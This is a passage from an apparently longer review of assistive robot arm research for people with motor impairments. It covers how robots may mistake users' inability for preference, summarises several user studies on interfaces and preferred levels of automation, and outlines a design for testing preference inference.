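Even a clear answer may describe what the user expects of the robot and not what they would ideally like. Suppose someone asks for half a cup of coffee after the robot has spilled a full one. One user in ten would want half a cup even from a robot that never spilled, and 80% of the others ask for half after seeing a spill. The probability that this user really prefers half a cup is then

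$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times0.8}=12\%$$

If a user wants half-full cups only because the robot's arm is unsteady, and the robot records this as a lasting preference, it will keep serving half-full cups after an upgrade steadies its arm. This is similar to mistaking a user's inability for a preference, but here the robot's own inability causes the error.

Expectations can also be too high. In the videos that Shankar and colleagues showed, a competent human operator controlled the robot's arm remotely to make its performance consistent. Participants who were happy with a given speed or distance in the videos might want more room around a robot that handled the plates by itself.

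Asking users for their reasons would help separate what they prefer from what they expect to happen. Shankar and colleagues' software already attaches a reason to every rule, though it infers some of these reasons itself. If a user wants the robot to move slowly because it might hit their wheelchair, the robot could demonstrate that it stops in time and then ask again. The demonstration should not change the answer of a user who wants slow movement because sudden movements set off their spasms.

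## What have studies with motor-impaired participants found?

Most participants in the experiments described so far had no motor impairment, and imitating one for an hour is a poor substitute for living with an injury for years. Studies with motor-impaired people are small, and few involve inferring what the user wants. They do show where results from unimpaired participants can mislead, and how much help disabled users say they would like.

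### Do results from unimpaired people carry over?

*Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) compared eight people with spinal cord injuries and twelve without. Each person did two household tasks, such as scooping cereal or unscrewing a jar, with a three-axis joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff. One injured participant could not use the joystick, and another, who wore a neck brace, could not use the head array.

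The number of mode switches and the smoothness of people's commands depended strongly on the interface, and injury made no clear difference to either. Uninjured people's difficulty ratings also depended strongly on the interface, but the injured group reported only one moderate difference, rating the sip-and-puff harder than the head array. The two groups also differed significantly in how difficult they found the joystick. A designer who tested only uninjured people could therefore overestimate how much a better interface would help.

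The signs of difficulty differed too. These are the correlations between how hard people found a task and what the researchers measured during it:

| Measure | People with spinal cord injuries | Uninjured people |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Mode switches | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Frequency of commands | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Smoothness of the arm's path | −0.47 | −0.65 |

Based on the squared correlations, the time a task took accounted for about 30% of the variation in difficulty among uninjured participants but only 8% among injured ones. A robot that offered help whenever a task ran long would therefore suit uninjured people much better. The groups also differed in average age (27 and 45), and only one injured participant was a woman, so injury may not explain all of the difference.

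People with motor impairments may move more like unimpaired people than one would expect. *An Evolution of Assistive Robot Control to Meet End-User Ability* (Thompson, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that uses motion sensors to turn shoulder and upper-arm movements into commands. Three men with spinal cord injuries at C3 to C5 made a series of prompted movements, such as raising a shoulder or moving an elbow outwards. The sensors recorded 74% as much motion from them as from unimpaired people. Most of the difference was in the shoulders, while the arms moved about as much in both groups.

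That figure describes how far people moved and is little evidence of whether they could stop at a chosen point or hold a position. The study also excluded people with tremor, spasms or other significant involuntary movements. Thompson and colleagues later tested their control scheme with a real arm over 13 sessions, but the only participant was an uninjured man.

Four uninjured members of the laboratory moved their shoulders and arms freely for two minutes. Their movements varied along only about 2.7 independent dimensions, but steering the robot's hand requires six. The researchers therefore prompted people to make each kind of movement separately. Software that assumed free movement shows everything a person can do would underestimate the abilities of even someone with no impairment.

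In *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots*, Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak (2023) ran the same study with 13 unimpaired people and then with 10 people who had motor impairments. Participants across the United States used a web browser to steer a Stretch robot in a kitchen. They could set the robot to move for two seconds per click, to move for as long as they held a button down, or to start with one click and stop with another.

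Participants with and without motor impairments drove the robot faster with settings they had chosen themselves. When they controlled the arm, practice mattered more than the settings. Most people in both groups liked holding the button down. No motor-impaired participant chose two-second steps, because repeated clicking tired them, but some unimpaired participants chose steps because they were afraid that continuous movement would damage the robot. One man with a C4 injury could not finish one task with the default setting because his head array could not hold a button down.

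A record of these choices would not include the reasons for them. Software trained only on data from the unimpaired group might interpret a preference for steps as a sign of caution and offer a slower robot to everyone who chose steps.

### How much help do users want?

Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, had ten people with spinal cord injuries use a robot arm for one or two hours a week over three weeks. One group steered the arm manually, and the other supervised it while it worked by itself. The manual group was significantly more satisfied.

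Other early studies had different results. *An Approach for Online User Customization of Shared Autonomy*, by Jain and Argall, cites one in which people preferred full autonomy for complex movements, and another in which strong help was better on hard tasks but people disagreed about easy ones. It proposes letting users set the level of help themselves with a knob, a slider or buttons. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, tuned their own assistance, and all of them arrived at a setting.

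Such a control can hide what a user wants. In Jain and Argall's single-button design, one press increases the help and two presses in quick succession reduce it. Someone who can't press twice in time can therefore increase the help but not reduce it. A robot that treated the final setting as a preference would infer that this person likes a lot of help.

The largest of the later studies, *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024), tested a system that replaces fixed control modes with movements suited to the situation. Smart glasses show a suggested movement as an arrow, which may combine several directions, and the user either follows it or switches to another. The study took place at a trade fair for rehabilitation and care in Düsseldorf. All 24 participants used wheelchairs, and their diagnoses included muscular dystrophy, multiple sclerosis and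 stroke. Depending on what they could do, 16 controlled the robot arm with head movements and eight with a joystick, and 16 people also tried large buttons.

All participants managed to move objects from a shelf to a basket, in 81 trials in total. Times and the number of mode switches did not differ significantly between the three devices. But most people found the system strenuous at first, and those who already used a robot arm with a joystick had trouble transferring their skills. Some wanted manual control as an alternative, which the system did not offer. Participants also wished the system would indicate which object it was aiming for.

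Goldau and colleagues then asked participants how much automation they would like, on a scale from none to full. The most common answer was the midpoint, most of the others chose a lower level, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants said they wanted to stay independent of technical devices, though they agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential. This is good evidence against a robot that takes over by default, but weaker evidence for any particular level of automation, because participants had just tried one system for about an hour and were comparing it with manual and fully automatic versions they had not used that day.

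Two studies by a group at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the University of Pittsburgh let people compare using a robotic arm with and without software assistance. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2024), ten people at a sports event for veterans in wheelchairs used an arm to make popcorn. They did this once by moving the arm near an object and tapping a screen so that software would do the precise part, and once entirely by joystick. Using only the joystick was significantly more mentally demanding, but participants still preferred it, mainly for the freedom and the sense of accomplishment.

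In a third attempt, participants could ask for help at any time from a researcher who played the part of the robot's software, and seven of the ten did. Three of them asked because they could not see well enough, for instance when the arm blocked their view, and one because the arm had become tangled. Four also asked for information, such as how close the gripper was. A robot that took over at every difficulty would give these people more help than they asked for. But eight of the ten could already drink from a cup unaided, and people with less arm function might have asked for help more often.

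The VA Office of Research and Development's *Evaluation of Vision-Guided Shared Control for Assistive Robotics Manipulators (ARM Control)* is the public registry entry for the group's larger trial. It lists time, success, workload and usability as outcomes, but not which method people preferred. Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025), who also asked about preference, report the results in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*. They recruited 21 people, used the first five to refine the procedure and lost four more to illness or scheduling. The remaining twelve used both methods to get a drink and make popcorn.

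| | Joystick only | With vision-guided help |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the cabinet | 39% | over 90% |
| Poured the kernels into the jug | 78% | over 90% |
| Put the lid on the jug | 57% | 67% |
| Median workload, drink (0 to 100) | 40.4 | 22.5 |
| Median workload, popcorn (0 to 100) | 50.4 | 24.6 |
| Preferred by | 5 people | 6 people |

One person liked the joystick and the vision-guided help equally. People who preferred the joystick valued control, flexibility and the chance to improve, and several tried to "beat" the software. Those who preferred help found it less effort, especially when they were tired or distracted. Everyone used the vision-guided method first, so practice should have favoured the joystick. This makes the better results with help more convincing. The order may also have made the joystick more popular.

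The cabinet door is a real case of a missing movement. To open it, the robot's hand must follow an arc, which on this arm requires the mode that turns the wrist. Several people avoided that mode and moved the hand in straight lines instead, and the door bounced back. One participant said that "the wrist ones are really hard". The researchers knew that everyone wanted the door open because they had set the goal. A robot that had to learn the goal from the joystick alone might have inferred that these people did not want to turn the wrist, or were only trying to nudge the door.

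### Muscle signals at home

A person with a paralysed wrist may still activate the muscles that used to move it, and electromyography (EMG) can measure the electrical activity of those muscles. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) used EMG to let a man control a Stretch robot in his own home. He was 39, had lived with a complete C5 injury for 19 years and had never used a robot at home before.

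He wore a fabric sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm. The software divided the signals into windows of 80 milliseconds and turned each window into a map of muscle activity across the forearm. A neural network for each arm used the map to predict which gesture he was attempting, such as bending the wrist back or turning the palm up. To prevent accidental movements, the robot acted only if at least 6 of the last 11 predictions agreed. Any prediction with a confidence below 75% counted as rest.

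In the first five days, the researchers tried five gestures on each arm, counting rest as one. The right arm's signals were too hard to tell apart, so they reduced that arm's set to three. In tests with prompted gestures over the following week, the software was correct 90.9% of the time for the left arm and 98.0% for the right. The right arm's score was higher partly because the software had fewer gestures to distinguish. The software needed retraining about twice a day, usually because a sleeve had shifted.

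Two sets of gestures can't cover every joint of a mobile robot, so the man still switched between three control modes, by voice or by holding both wrists back. He could also ask the robot to line itself up with an object he named, or to help him drive to another room. The robot followed the planned route only while he signalled for it to move, and his turns overrode the planner's if they conflicted.

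Over the twelve days he completed 11 tasks, including drinking through a straw, wiping his face and scratching his shoulder. The tasks took between 124 and 754 seconds. When he controlled the robot directly, he became about 33 seconds faster each day at getting a drink. Fetching an energy drink from the kitchen took 738 seconds in one attempt without help, and an average of 517 seconds in two attempts with it. The help came on later days, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The help could also slow him down. In one case, the camera misidentified a two-coloured cup as its lid, which added over a minute to the task.

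A researcher stayed nearby throughout, and the arm touched the man's torso once without hurting him. Yang and colleagues also collected signals from a second man, aged 74, whose gestures were easier to decode, but he did not control the robot at home. The deployment shows that one person with a severe injury could control a robot this way, but not how many others could or whether he would have done better with a mouth-operated joystick.

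### What a new channel can reveal

Suppose a man wants the robot to turn its hand but cannot twist his joystick. The missing twist is not evidence about what he wants, so a robot that starts with a 50% probability that he wants the turn should stay there. Now suppose he wears a sleeve that detects 90% of his attempts to turn his wrist and gives a false signal 5% of the time when he isn't trying. A signal raises the probability that he wants the turn to about 95%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 10%.

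The new channel therefore lets the robot learn from what he doesn't do as well as from what he does, but only while the sleeve works as expected. If fatigue reduced the share of attempts it registered to 50%, there would still be a 34% probability that he had made an attempt when the sleeve registered none. Something similar happened in the home study, when the man had not slept and seemed to miss several prompts. The rule that turns doubtful signals into "rest" is a sensible safeguard against unwanted movement, but it has the same effect, because a robot that learned preferences from the output would record a weak attempt as no attempt.

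Yang and colleagues had chosen most of the tasks from research on what people with paralysis need, but the man suggested one himself, which was to photograph his aquarium. He could not easily operate a tablet camera by hand, so the robot held the tablet while he aimed it with his gestures and took the picture by voice. The researchers learned of this wish because he told them, and it would not have appeared in any log. But the sleeves let him act on it, and with practice his choice of view could become evidence of what he likes to photograph.

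### How far the evidence goes

| Study | People with motor impairments | Time with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 10 | 1 to 2 hours a week for three weeks |
| Nejati Javaremi and Argall | 8 | One session |
| Ranganeni and colleagues | 10 | 90 minutes |
| Styler and colleagues, 2024 | 10 | Up to 2 hours |
| Goldau and colleagues | 24 | About an hour |
| Styler and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | Two visits of up to 3 hours |
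| Yang and colleagues | 1 | 12 days |

Samples of this size give imprecise estimates. In the VA trial, 6 of the 11 people who had a preference chose the vision-guided method. If those 11 were a random sample of wheelchair users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

An average may also not match any individual participant, because people with the same diagnosis differ so much. In *Freedom to Choose*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 people about the kinds of input they would like to use for everyday tasks. Three had spinal cord injuries at C5. One described being paralysed from the shoulder down, another had some wrist function, and the third could use the biceps but not the triceps. A single result for "C5 users" could therefore combine people who need different interfaces.

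Short sessions mostly measure how people learn. Participants in Goldau and colleagues' study thought they would need from a few hours to several weeks to become proficient. But the VA researchers had to split a planned six-hour visit in two because people became too tired to concentrate. The choice of participants also matters, since two of the twelve people in that trial scored as having no difficulty with self-care.

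Several of these studies suggest that speed, though the easiest result to measure, is a poor measure of what users value. People preferred a joystick even though it was slower and took more effort, and time was only weakly related to difficulty among those with spinal cord injuries. A robot trained to minimise time would learn to take over from someone who enjoys doing the task. However, most of those who chose the joystick were newcomers enjoying a challenge. One participant in the VA trial expected the novelty to wear off, and could imagine wanting the software's help to serve a guest a drink.

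### A direct test of "cannot" and "does not want"

None of these experiments measured whether a robot mistakes inability for preference. The researchers usually set the goal, so the robot had little chance to misjudge what the person wanted. The two people with spinal cord injuries who tested command correction were also given a task, and the ten adults with paralysis who gave spoken preferences did not steer a robot. Jain's study did infer goals from people with motor impairments, but different people used the joystick and the sip-and-puff, so it could not compare the two interfaces for the same person.

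In a direct test, the same person would teach the robot the same task through two interfaces with different limits. From each set of demonstrations, the robot would learn a preference, such as how level to keep a cup. Since a new interface shouldn't change what the person wants, a large difference between the two learned preferences would mean that the robot had learned something about the interface.

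Some difference is normal because people vary from day to day, so the researchers would test each interface again on another day. If the inferred preferences agreed 85% of the time when the interface was the same and 60% when it differed, the 25-percentage-point gap would be a fair estimate of the interface's effect.

Agreement among the robot's inferences is not enough, because a robot that always inferred "doesn't care" would agree with itself perfectly. The test also needs an independent record of what the person wants, which researchers could get by having the person choose between pairs of movements. They should ask which movement the robot should make when it works by itself, so that the effort of steering doesn't affect the answer. They should also show each pair more than once and allow "neither" as an answer.

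The tasks would have to include movements that people leave out on purpose. Suppose 40 movements are missing from the demonstrations. The participants' own choices show that they wanted 30 of them but couldn't make them, and disliked the other 10. Two very crude methods would then score as follows:

| Method | Wanted movements recorded as unwanted | Unwanted movements recorded as wanted | Correct overall |
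|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every gap as a preference | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 25% |
| Treats every gap as an inability | 0 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 75% |

The second method's overall score looks respectable, although the method ignores every dislike these people have. A study should report the two kinds of error separately, and for each person as well as on average, because a method may work for people with weakness but fail for people with tremor.

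The test could be informative with just one participant. That person would complete five pairs of sessions, using one interface in each session of a pair, with a coin toss deciding which comes first. If the interface made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance that the robot would infer a stronger liking for a tilted cup from the sip-and-puff in all five pairs. That result would be good evidence that the robot was misreading this person, but it wouldn't show whether the robot misreads other users.
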